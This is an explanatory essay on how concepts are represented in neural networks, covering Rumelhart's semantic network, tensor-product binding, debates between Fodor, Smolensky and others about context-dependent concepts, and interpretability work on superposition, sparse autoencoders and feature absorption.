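This recovery is hard to use as a test for distributed storage, though. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) separates true recovery, which depends on having learned the omitted items before, from generalisation, which doesn't. A small re-run of the experiment with another learning method, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, found little of either. It set half of the weights permanently to zero and retrained the network on 18 of the 20 words. Accuracy on the features of the other two words rose by an average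 of 2.0 percentage points over 30 runs, with individual runs between −10 and +15. Even this small gain may be generalisation, because the meanings in this version shared features by design, and with unrelated meanings there was no recovery. The damage was also of a different kind, since retraining can remove noise from a weight but cannot restore one fixed at zero. A network that fails to recover omitted words may therefore still have distributed representations.

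### The Rumelhart network: one item, several questions

The word network has only one task, which is to produce a meaning. David Rumelhart designed a network around 1990 that answers several kinds of question about the same thing, and Rogers and McClelland built their theory of conceptual knowledge on it. It deals with eight living things, including a canary, a salmon and an oak, and with four relations: "is a", "is", "can" and "has". To find out what a canary can do, it works as follows:

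1. The experimenter switches on one input unit for "canary" and another for "can".
2. The canary unit produces a pattern over a group of units called the representation layer. The "can" unit has no connection to this layer.
3. The next layer, called the hidden layer, receives both the canary pattern and the signal from the "can" unit.
4. The hidden layer activates the output units for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

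The weights start as small random numbers, so the first answers are meaningless. After each example, the training procedure compares the output with the correct answer, traces the error back through the connections and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

A smaller version with made-up numbers shows how the two layers differ. Suppose the canary's pattern in the representation layer is (0.9, 0.2), which gives two hidden units inputs of 1.6 and −0.3. The relation "can" adds 1 and −2 to these inputs, while "has" adds −2 and 2. The total inputs are then (2.6, −2.3) for "can" and (−0.4, 1.7) for "has". Each hidden unit turns its total input x into an activation of 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives (0.93, 0.09) for "can" and (0.40, 0.85) for "has". The canary therefore has the same pattern in the representation layer for both questions but quite different patterns in the hidden layer.

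In this small network, the canary pattern is the concept, and the relation is an operator that determines what the rest of the network does with it. A similar network could use one pattern for cups and output "hold tea" when the relation is "can" and "a handle" when it is "has". Someone who recorded only from the hidden layer might conclude that the network had no fixed concept of a canary, although the previous layer contains one.

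The mixing is useful because adding up the evidence from each input isn't always enough. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. If an output unit adds up the weights of the letters and responds above some threshold, the totals for "wig" and "leg" must exceed the threshold, while those for "weg" and "lig" must not. But the two words together contain the same letters as the two non-words, so both pairs have the same combined total and no set of weights can work. Units that respond to the combinations "wi" and "le" solve the problem.

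The network can also infer properties of things that were not in its training data. To add the fact that a sparrow is a bird, Rumelhart left all the weights unchanged and adjusted only the pattern in the representation layer until the output for "bird" was right. The resulting pattern resembled those for robin and canary. When he then tested the network on what a sparrow has and can do, it activated wings, feathers and flying, and partly activated "sing", which in training had applied only to the canary.

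The input has one unit for each item, which a localist might object to. Rogers and McClelland call this a simplification and report similar results with distributed inputs. They also regard the output features as simplified, since a person chose them. According to *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, a network that starts from raw pixels can reproduce several of the results. Unlike the units in the crockery example, those in the representation layer don't stand for nameable features. Their patterns show which items are alike, but the rest of the network has to turn these patterns into properties.

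The canary's pattern stays the same across relations because Rumelhart gave the relation units no connection to the layer where it forms. His network shows that one fixed pattern is enough to answer several kinds of question, but not that a network would develop one if it were free to do otherwise. Rogers and McClelland think that activation in the human brain also flows backwards, from properties to items. If so, the question asked could change the canary's pattern too.

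### New learning can overwrite old

In the crockery example, a single lesson about mugs reduced the output for cups from 1 to 0.44. In larger networks, quickly adding new facts can destroy much of what the network had already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic interference. Like generalisation, it occurs because different items use the same weights.

Alternating between old and new examples solved the problem for cups and mugs, and Rogers and McClelland use the same remedy for larger networks. But people can learn a fact after hearing it once, so Rogers and McClelland adopt the theory that the brain has two learning systems. A fast one in and around the hippocampus stores new experiences in patterns that overlap as little as possible. A slow one in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, uses overlapping patterns and gradually learns what many experiences have in common.

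Studies of brain damage support this division. People with damage to the hippocampus keep their general knowledge but cannot quickly add to it, whereas people whose temporal neocortex has wasted away can lose much of their general knowledge and still store new information rapidly. But the theory also supports localists on one point, because it implies that heavily overlapping patterns are unsuitable for learning something from a single experience.

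### Keeping two things apart

The other standard objection is the superposition catastrophe, in which a network adds two patterns and the sum may not show which features belong to which item. The simplest remedy is a separate group of units for each role, such as the item on top and the item underneath. Tensor-product binding is more general. It represents each role as a pattern too, and multiplies every number in the item's pattern by every number in the role's.

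Let cup be (1, 0, 1) and saucer (0, 1, 1), and let the role "on top" be (1, 1) and "underneath" (1, −1). If the network simply adds the two items, it gets (1, 1, 2) whichever is on top. With binding, each item becomes a grid with one row for each of its own numbers and one column for each of the role's. For a cup on a saucer:

| Cup × on top | Saucer × underneath | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
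| 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2, 0 |

A saucer on a cup gives a different sum, with rows (1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). To recover the pattern for the object on top, the network multiplies each row of the sum by (1, 1) entry by entry, adds the two products and divides by 2. For the cup on the saucer, this gives (1, 0, 1), the pattern for cup. Using (1, −1) instead gives (0, 1, 1), the pattern for saucer. The answers are exact because the two role patterns are at right angles, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.

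This is also a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A network that can represent a cup on a saucer in this way can also represent a saucer on a cup, even though the pattern for cup doesn't appear unchanged in either sum.

Binding an item of 1,000 numbers to a role of 100 this way takes 100,000 numbers, and putting the result inside a larger thought multiplies that count again. Piantadosi and colleagues discuss a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures, some of which avoid this growth by multiplying two equally long vectors entry by entry. To store two presidents' birthplaces, such a system multiplies the vector for Washington by the vector for Virginia, does the same with Johnson and Texas, and adds the results. Dividing the total by the vector for Johnson gives the vector for Texas plus some noise. If the vectors are long and random, they are nearly at right angles to one another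 and the noise resembles none of them, so the system can pick out Texas as the closest match.

But vectors for similar concepts shouldn't be at right angles. Suppose a network binds the eight-number pattern for cup to "table" and the one for mug to "sink", and someone asks where the cup is. Cup and mug have a similarity of 0.75, so the answer is the pattern for "table" plus 0.75 times the pattern for "sink". The same overlap that spread a fact from cups to mugs now mixes the mug's location into the answer about the cup. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that each task might use its own transformed version of a shared vector, so items could be close together for judging similarity and far apart for binding.

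### One vector for every task

That suggestion is part of a larger proposal by Piantadosi and colleagues, who think that people store one vector for each concept in long-term memory and that each task applies its own transformation to it. This extends the design of the Rumelhart network to more tasks. Learning adjusts the vectors to work well for all the tasks at once, so what someone learns in one task is available in the others.

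To support their hope of unifying older theories, they point out that distances between vectors can represent how typical an example is. This would explain why people accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird". Language models can also produce definitions from vectors, and can treat a phrase like "items you would give someone to celebrate their book" much like a single word.

This flexibility is also a weakness in the argument. If vectors can imitate symbols, definitions and whole computer programs, almost anything people do is compatible with their concepts being vectors. The claim that all tasks share one vector is easier to prove wrong and therefore more interesting, but the tasks in the proposal are mainly judging similarity, listing features, categorising, defining and using language, and don't include gripping or catching. Piantadosi and colleagues also leave open whether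 the numbers in a vector correspond to synapses, neurons or whole brain regions, so neuroscientists can't yet work out from the theory where to look for the vector for cups.

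## The case that a concept is assembled anew for each use

Piantadosi and colleagues think people store one vector for cups and transform it for each task. Defenders of context-dependent assembly think the representation used in each task comes mostly from the transformation, and some doubt that a fixed vector exists.

### From four uses to no single representation

The argument runs as follows:

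1. Each use of a cup needs some of what a person knows about cups, and no use needs all of it.
2. Many uses leave little time. Someone catching a cup may have about a second, so activating irrelevant knowledge would be wasteful and might interfere.
3. A mind therefore activates mainly the units that carry relevant information, along with the operators that turn this information into a grip, a sentence, a definition or a catch.
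4. These units and operators together are what represents the cup on that occasion.
5. If no unit or pattern belongs to every such group, then no single thing in the mind is the concept of a cup.
6. In that case, having the concept means being able to put together the right group when a use calls for it.

An invented example shows what the groups might contain:

| Use | Units for | Operators |
|---|---|---|
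| Picking up | width, weight, handle, distance | choosing a grip, planning the reach |
| Describing | colour, material, shape, handle | selecting what the listener needs, finding words |
| Defining | shape, purpose, usual contents, similar categories | comparing with glasses and bowls, testing counterexamples |
| Catching | width, distance, speed, direction | estimating arrival time, correcting the hand's path |

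The rows for picking up and catching a cup both include width and distance. The rows for picking up and describing both include the handle, and those for describing and defining both include shape. But defining and catching have no units in common, so no unit appears in all four rows. One could also divide the rows further. Gripping the rim and gripping the handle require different hand openings, so even picking up a cup covers at least two groups of units.

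The weakest step in the argument is inferring what the mind activates from what a use needs. In Rumelhart's network, the same canary pattern is active whatever the question, and later layers pick out the relevant properties. Activating the whole pattern requires no extra resources in a small network, and it might require very little in a brain. Someone who believes in a single vector can therefore accept the whole table and describe it as one vector for cups and four operators that each read a different part of it. The two descriptions differ only in whether the parts that an operator doesn't read are also active.

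The argument also needs an account of memory. People don't assemble the concept of a cup from nothing, so something that persists between uses must lead to the groups of units for cups rather than those for ladders.

### One stored element and many active atoms

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore gives such an account in *Consciousness in Human and Machine* (2008). His generic model of thought, meant to cover both people and artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), has two parts. The background is long-term memory, which contains exactly one entity, called an element, for each concept. The foreground contains the concepts the system is currently using, as entities called atoms. Someone looking at three chairs might have three [chair] atoms in the foreground but would still have only one [chair] element in the background.

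Concepts in this model can stand for things, processes such as [sitting], relationships such as [on], and operators such as [describe]. The atoms do much of the processing themselves. For example, a [cat] atom linked to a [crouching-posture] atom tends to activate [pounce]. Other operators create a new element for a new combination of atoms, build a cluster that represents a situation in more detail, or construct analogies.

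Loosemore distinguishes two roles for an atom. When the system sees a chair, a [chair] atom is part of its representation of the scene. When the system asks itself "What is a chair?", a [chair] atom becomes the target that operators unpack. If the answer is that a chair has four legs and is used for sitting on, the operators have activated [sitting] and [function-of], and a cluster that includes [legs], [four] and [part-of]. A different questioner might get a different answer, because the process also draws on representations of who is asking, what they want and what kind of explanation suits the occasion. Loosemore therefore thinks of this unpacking as an open-ended collection of context-dependent mechanisms.

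If the same account holds for cups, a person reaching for one has a [cup] atom among atoms for the table and the wish to drink, and a person defining the word has a [cup] atom as the target. The neighbouring atoms and the operators differ, but both [cup] atoms come from the same element, so each assembly has a fixed starting point. Loosemore uses this account only as a framework, a convenient language for a theory of consciousness, and he says that nothing in that theory depends on the framework's details.

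Loosemore's later account is quite different. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), a paper about AI safety, contrasts two classes of AI design. In one, "Canonical Logical AI", atoms represent things in the world, and logical machinery connects them into statements. The mapping from atoms to things must be more or less transparent, so a thing cannot correspond to a cluster of atoms that have no clear meaning individually. The atoms also cannot contain active machinery that makes their combinations unpredictable.

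"Swarm relaxation" designs have neither restriction. Their atoms may represent things, but are just as likely to have no meaning that an observer could name. The atoms keep changing state to satisfy many weak constraints between them, much as the letter and word units in the reading model settled on TIME.

In the 2008 framework, an atom encodes a whole concept, and context determines what happens to it. In the 2014 account, a concept may take a cluster of atoms. The definition of swarm relaxation doesn't require each concept to have a single long-term element, or its cluster to change between uses. If cups activated the same cluster every time, that cluster would be an ordinary distributed representation. One could combine the two accounts by treating each 2008 atom as a cluster of smaller ones. Neither account depends on the claim that gripping a cup and defining one have no representation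 in common.

Loosemore supports swarm relaxation by counting examples. He knows of no logical system with general intelligence, but of about seven billion swarm systems that have it, namely people. This count assumes that people are swarm systems, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would dispute.

### One signal with many effects

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought of the mind as a collection of agencies that each do a limited job. In *Polynemes*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he asks how one message can have an appropriate effect on many of them. A polyneme is an agent that sends the same signal to several agencies. The polyneme for the word "apple" puts the colour, shape and size agencies into unrelated states that represent red, round and apple-sized, respectively.

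Minsky's explanation is that each agency has learned its own response to the signal, as if it had a private dictionary. Connections he calls K-lines store these responses. Each K-line only has to learn which partial state to bring about in its own agency, so the memory is close to where the mind uses it.

A signal for cups could work the same way. It might prepare a range of grips in one agency, make words available in another and supply the cup's real width to a third, which estimates when the cup will arrive. The agencies would not need to share a code. The same signal would occur in every use, but it would contain no information about cups, so someone who recorded only the signal could not find out whether cups have handles.

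If each agency has a private dictionary, a fact learned in one use of a concept doesn't automatically spread to its other uses. For example, someone's grip agency may learn that a certain kind of cup is heavier than it looks without their language agency becoming able to say so. Shared weights, by contrast, spread facts even between different concepts, such as from cups to mugs.

Polynemes also explain how responses differ between agencies better than how one agency's response varies between uses. If the grip agency always gave the same response to the cup signal, people would grasp a cup the same way whether they wanted to drink from it or move it. So the agency must combine the cup signal with signals about the person's purpose and the position of the handle.

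### Coffee minus the cup

Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that context can change the inside of a representation. He took up a suggestion by Pylyshyn, who had proposed that the connectionist representation of coffee is the pattern for a cup with coffee minus the pattern for a cup without coffee. With the features that Smolensky uses to illustrate this, the subtraction is:

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
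|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The five remaining features represent coffee, but only coffee as it appears in a cup. In the version of the example in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand, 1991), starting from a can instead gives burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder, a tree gives brown beans hanging in mid-air, and a man gives a cup with coffee. The representation of a cup would vary in the same way. Subtracting an empty shelf from a shelf with a cup on it would leave a cup as it appears on a shelf, and doing the same with a hand would leave a cup as it appears in a hand.

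Smolensky points out that the pattern doesn't divide neatly into cup and coffee, because one of its features, "brown liquid touching porcelain", depends on how the two interact. He also says that the context of a coffee pattern is part of the pattern itself, whereas a symbol's context consists of the other symbols around it. He thinks the different coffee patterns still have a family resemblance, and that this approximate sameness explains why thoughts about coffee in different places have similar consequences. In a symbolic system, the explanation would be that exactly the same symbol occurs in each thought.

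The contexts in his example are containers and places, so it shows how the pattern for a thing could vary with its surroundings. The claim that the pattern also varies with use, such as between gripping the thing and defining it, goes beyond the example.

### Can context-dependent parts explain systematic thought?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied to Smolensky that connectionism faces a dilemma. If it cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate basis for a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity through processes that respond to the parts of representations, it only describes how to build a classical mind out of units.

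In a passage that Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*, Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent, or part, of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. According to Aydede, their main worry about Smolensky's tensor products is that the patterns for the separate items don't literally occur in the combined pattern, so they cannot cause anything and the network cannot be responding to them.

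This worry doesn't apply to the coffee in the cup, because whenever all six units in the table are active, the five for coffee are active too and can affect the rest of the network. But the example lacks a part that recurs, since the five units for coffee in a cup are not the ones for coffee in a can. If the two patterns share nothing, the example doesn't explain why people who can think about coffee in a cup can also think about coffee in a can. If they share something, such as the unit for a burnt smell, that unit begins to look like a symbol for coffee. So the dilemma is a problem for the coffee example when one treats it as a complete account of how people combine concepts.

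Fodor and McLaughlin object that one can wire a network to represent "a loves b" if and only if it represents "b loves a", but could just as easily pair "a loves b" with *The Last of the Mohicans*. Hadley doubts that any connectionist system of the time would do better if their analysis were correct. This argument works less well against tensor products. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that the objection is true of connectionist networks in general but not of Smolensky's design, in which a network that can represent either "a loves b" or "b loves a" can also represent the other.

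Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a vector has no unique division into parts. But as Guarini points out, a classical system also needs suitable wiring to make it divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces, and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". Smolensky (2019), in slides from a talk, goes further and says that classical theories merely stipulate systematicity. In *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, Fodor (1997) objected that the vectors in Smolensky's later work encode classical trees whose structure is supposed to explain thought "acausally". He thought this claimed the explanatory benefits of classical structure without giving that structure any causal role.

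Aydede seems right that Fodor and McLaughlin assume, without much argument, that a process can respond only to parts that are literally present. Chalmers's experiment with active and passive sentences is small-scale evidence against that assumption. But the defence of tensor products doesn't help the view that people assemble concepts anew for each use. A tensor-product network starts with the same pattern for Jack in every role and changes it by multiplication. Its systematicity comes from that fixed pattern, so it supports Piantadosi and colleagues at least as much as it supports context-dependent assembly.

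### A strong version and a weak one

The cognitive scientists Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan go further than Loosemore, Minsky or Smolensky. They hold that people construct every concept, even a familiar one such as "cup", from the cues available each time they use it, and that no part of a concept stays the same in every context.

A brain is probably never in exactly the same state twice, so two activations of any concept will differ a little. Context-dependent assembly is therefore an interesting thesis only if the differences are more than noise. In its strong version, no unit, pattern or signal takes part in every use of the concept of a cup. In its weak version, a common core takes part in every use, and much of the rest varies.

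Loosemore's 2008 framework and Minsky's polynemes are both weak versions of the claim that a concept is assembled anew for each use, because Loosemore's framework has a permanent element for each concept and a polyneme's signal is constant. Smolensky's family resemblance is compatible with either the weak or the strong version, since the members of a family may or may not all share a feature.

In a weak version, the core might contain most of what a person knows about cups, such as their usual size and purpose, with only details added for each use. A core this large would make the weak version hard to distinguish from the theory that people store one vector and transform it for each task. The core might instead be only a pointer to knowledge about cups that is stored elsewhere. Damage to either kind of core should impair every use of the concept. If the strong version is true, damage could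 remove any one use and leave the others intact, although damage to an operator that transforms a stored vector for one task could have the same effect.

### What makes them all patterns of a cup?

Lormand points out that "context-dependent" covers two situations. One symbol may change its meaning with its context, or different symbols may express the same meaning, as "sofa" and "couch" do. If people have separate patterns for gripping, describing, defining and catching a cup, and all of these patterns represent a cup, then they are like "sofa" and "couch", and something must give them the same meaning.

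Lormand doesn't think Smolensky has shown what that is in the case of coffee. On his reading, the coffee patterns don't depend on context. If each unit has a fixed meaning, then the five active units together mean hot brown liquid that has curved sides, smells burnt and touches porcelain, and they would mean this in any context. He also argues that if the supposed pattern for a cup with coffee meant "cup with coffee", it should respond to a cup of coffee beans. It would not, and it might respond to a fake. A mind could have all of Smolensky's patterns and still not represent the liquid in the cup, the granules in the can and the beans on the tree as the same kind of stuff.

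The same problem arises when people use cups. Someone who burns their fingers picking up a cup can immediately warn others that it is hot. The information has to get from the representation used for gripping to the one used for talking, and still be linked to the cup.

One possible answer is that each pattern overlaps with another, even if no part is common to them all. Lormand considers this answer on Smolensky's behalf, suggesting that the mind might treat two patterns as being about coffee if it can find a chain of sufficiently overlapping patterns between them. In the table of uses, such a chain leads from defining through describing and picking up to catching. Lormand doubts that the mind could keep such chains from extending to patterns about tea or cocoa beans.

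The difficulty is worse with cups, because overlap tends to group representations by use. Picking up a mug requires the same four kinds of information as picking up a cup, often with similar values. Judged by overlap, the pattern for gripping a cup belongs with the pattern for gripping a mug, not with the pattern for defining a cup, with which it shares nothing in the table. One could reasonably conclude that gripping doesn't involve the concept of a cup, only a representation of something with a certain width and a handle. But then the difference between gripping and defining would not be evidence about whether the concept has a core.

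In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) object more generally to relying on overlap. They criticize the philosopher Paul Churchland, who treats concepts as positions in a space and measures their similarity by the distance between them. They argue that similarity cannot substitute for sameness, because similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter.

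We usually explain why someone opens a cupboard by saying that they want a cup and believe there is one inside. This explanation works if the desire and the belief involve the same concept. If the belief involves a merely similar concept, such as that of a bowl, the person may well leave the cupboard shut. Fodor and Lepore make the same point with diamonds and imitation diamonds, which are similar by design, although people who want one rarely want the other. They also show that two things similar to a third may not be similar to each other. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't much like explosions. Likewise, the first and last patterns in a chain of overlapping patterns may have little in common.

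These arguments show that overlap alone is not enough to make patterns belong together. Overlap in a particular respect might still be enough, and Smolensky names one when he says that what the coffee patterns share accounts for their common consequences. But then the patterns belong together because of those consequences, not because of how much they overlap.

Another answer is that the patterns belong together because one can activate another. While someone holds a cup, the gripping pattern can activate the word "cup", which can activate a definition. But cups also bring saucers and coffee to mind, so activation alone isn't enough to make patterns part of the same concept. Loosemore similarly distinguishes analysing a concept from finding its associates, such as [lips] and [blood] for [red]. The links within a concept would have to do something more specific, such as transfer facts from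 one pattern to another. If a person learns by touch that a cup is hot, the link from the gripping pattern to the word "cup" should lead them to describe that cup as hot, but the link to the saucer shouldn't lead them to describe the saucer as hot. This seems the most promising answer for the strong version, since it doesn't require any unit to be active in every use. However, it requires a great many links, and each has to preserve which object a fact is about.

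A shared pointer would be simpler. Lormand suggests that a symbol might serve only to mark different patterns as being about the same thing, so that information about one bears on the others. Minsky's signal and Loosemore's long-term element could both do this for cups. Like Feldman's single units, a pointer also needs fewer connections. Linking 20 patterns through a pointer takes 20 connections, while linking every pair directly takes 190.

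Anyone who accepts a pointer gives up the strong version of context-dependent assembly. They also concede a good deal to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted a symbol that recurs with the same meaning in every thought about cups but didn't insist that it contain any knowledge about them. The remaining claim is that nearly everything a person knows about cups lies outside the symbol, and that different uses draw on this knowledge differently.

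### Sharing a concept with someone else

Two people can both think about cups even though their brains and knowledge differ. A pointer inside one person's head doesn't explain this, because the other person's pointer doesn't have to resemble it.

Comparing patterns doesn't obviously help either. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's representational space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and distance between points in different spaces is undefined.

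Two people's concepts are hard to compare when their dimensions differ. Suppose both people place cups at 0.8 for hollowness and 0.6 for having a handle, but one also has a dimension for fitting under the coffee machine, on which cups are at 0.9. If we ignore the extra dimension, their concepts are identical. If we set the other person's value to 0, their concepts are 0.9 apart. The vectors don't determine which method is right. People can also give the same dimensions different weights. In another of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person thinks that being well read matters for philosophers but not for engineers, and another thinks the opposite.

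Churchland replied that researchers had found mathematical ways to compare networks with different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore answered that he confuses a space whose dimensions are neurons with one whose dimensions are properties, such as being hollow. They argue that matching brain states across people doesn't by itself show that the matched states have the same meaning. They are right that a further argument is needed, but one may be available. If matched states in two people respond to the same objects and lead to the same descriptions and actions, that is evidence, though not proof, that the states mean the same.

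Causes outside the head could also explain how people share a concept. Churchland, as Fodor and Lepore understand him, accepts that a dimension for redness gets its meaning from its causal connection to red things. Fodor and Lepore ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't then get its meaning directly from dogs. Defenders of assembly could likewise say that two people's patterns, even if completely different, are both about cups because cups cause both. The same could hold for one person's patterns on different occasions. People could then share a concept even if the strong version were true. But this explanation works less well for gripping patterns, since mugs cause much the same ones as cups do. It also doesn't explain how someone who has just burnt their fingers can say that the cup is hot, which requires the patterns to be connected inside the head, through direct links or a pointer.

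## The case that a concept is a direction in activation space

Smolensky subtracted the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee, which left a representation of coffee as it appears in a cup. Much research on language models assumes that such subtractions give nearly the same result in any context. If so, a concept can be spread over thousands of units and still have a single representation, because the same direction, a fixed combination of those units, represents it in every context.

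Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate the assumption with an image-recognition network. They took the network's pattern for a picture of a pink ball, subtracted the pattern for a ball and added the pattern for an elephant. The result was close to the pattern for a pink elephant. Adding the patterns for an elephant and a pink ball also gave roughly the pattern for a picture of both, and the same worked with photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically clear in the network's patterns and absent in the raw pixels.

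### Reading a concept off a pattern

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the view down as a sum. With an error term added, it is

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e

Here x is the activation pattern in one layer, each d is the fixed direction of one concept, each a is how strongly that concept is present, and e is the part of x that the directions don't account for.

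Suppose a layer has four units, the direction for cups is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the direction for hot things is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). A warm cup, with a strength of 3 for "cup" and 1 for "hot", gives the pattern (2, 1, 2, 1). To recover the strength of "cup", one takes the dot product of the pattern and the cup direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. This gives 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3. The same calculation with the hot direction gives 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1. The first unit alone is not enough to recover the strength of "cup", because its activation would also be 2 if the strengths were 1 for "cup" and 3 for "hot".

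Representing concepts as directions suits the way networks compute. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out any concept represented by a direction in those inputs with a single step. For that reason, Elhage and colleagues expected other formats to be inefficient.

But addition alone can't fully explain how a network represents concepts, because an elephant and a pink ball give the same total as a pink elephant and a plain ball. This problem is called the superposition catastrophe. A network that can tell the two pairs apart may keep the difference in the error term, or it may have further directions for combinations such as "pink ball".

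### More directions than units

Four units have room for only four directions at right angles, and a language model presumably has far more concepts than units. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks fit in the extra concepts by letting directions overlap slightly. They call this superposition, a narrower use of the word than in the superposition catastrophe, where it meant adding any two patterns.

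The smallest example has three concepts and two units. The directions are as far apart as possible when they are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cups, (−0.5, 0.87) for bells and (−0.5, −0.87) for the moon. The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each concept changes the readings for the others.

| Present at strength 1 | Pattern | Reading for cup | Reading for bell | Reading for moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
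| Cup | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cup and bell | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cup, bell and moon | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only a cup is present, the readings for the bell and the moon should be 0 but are −0.5. This error is called interference. Many artificial units turn negative inputs into 0, which removes the interference here. When a cup and a bell are present, this correctly sets the moon's reading to 0, but the cup and the bell each read at half their real strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the pattern is the same as if none of them were there.

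Packing concepts together therefore helps only if they rarely occur together. If each of the three is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together half the time. If each is present one time in a hundred, two or more occur together only about three times in 10,000, so adding the third concept has almost no drawback.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

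Large layers have room for many more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Two random directions in a layer of 4,096 units typically have a dot product of about 1/64. If 30 other concepts were active at strength 1, together they would typically change the reading for "cup" by about 0.09.

Not every concept gets its own direction. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes small networks that had to store 1,000 features in far fewer dimensions. They represented frequent features better than rare ones, and the directions for most features had either nearly full length or nearly zero length. The data were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their own toy results applied to real networks.

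### Composing concepts and packing them

Hinton and colleagues had credited distributed representations with a large capacity and a tendency to apply facts about one thing to similar things. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, argued that these advantages come from two competing strategies.

A network can represent objects in four colours and four shapes in several ways. A local code has one unit for each of the 16 combinations. A compositional code has one unit per colour and one per shape, eight in total, and a blue square activates two of them. Anything the network learns about blue things then applies to blue shapes that were not in its training data. A third code numbers the 16 combinations in binary and needs only four units. This is the most extreme form of superposition and saves the most units, but a blue square may share no active units with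 a blue circle, and a weighted sum of the units can no longer pick out most of the colours.

The competition comes from the limited number of patterns. Ten units that are either on or off have 1,024 patterns. Ten concepts that can occur in any combination use all of them, but if no two concepts ever occurred together, there would be room for 1,024 concepts. Most real concepts occur together only a few at a time, which leaves patterns free for others. In a code that mixes both strategies, units A and B together might represent green while D and E together represent square, so each colour and shape has its own direction even though no unit is reserved for it.

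Olah also noted that a probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. In the local code, a probe can detect red by adding up the four units for red objects, even though nothing in that code stands for red. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Nobody has a list of a model's directions to begin with. From 2023, the usual way to look for them was to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe how it works:

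1. Researchers record the patterns in one layer of a language model while it processes a large amount of text.
2. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns each pattern x into a long list of strengths f, most of them zero.
3. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂.
4. Training adjusts both halves to make the loss as small as possible.

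Apart from an extra term that some designs need, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first part is the squared difference between the pattern and its reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the number of active directions or their total strength, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A higher λ means fewer active directions but a worse reconstruction.

The designer also chooses how many directions the autoencoder can learn, its dictionary size. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions for one layer of GPT-2 Small. As the dictionary grew, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of directions active for each pattern stayed between 35 and 44. A larger dictionary thus describes each pattern with about the same number of directions, drawn from a more specialised set.

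Researchers usually interpret a direction by looking at the passages on which it is most active. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The forum discussion *i am the golden gate bridge* notes that the resulting directions were active across languages and in both text and images. When the researchers greatly strengthened the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affected what the model wrote, though such a large change takes the model far outside its normal operation.

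### A direction can miss the obvious cases

Suppose a dictionary has one direction for crockery and one for cups. All cups are crockery, so a cup should activate both, but the penalty is lower if it activates only one. If the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the total strength is 2. A single direction halfway between them can produce the same pattern with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore tends to add the crockery component to the cup direction and switch off the crockery direction for cups. Someone who checked the crockery direction would find it active for plates, bowls and saucers, and could easily miss that it is inactive for cups.

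Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem and showed it first in an artificial case with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the direction for the general feature stopped responding whenever both were present.

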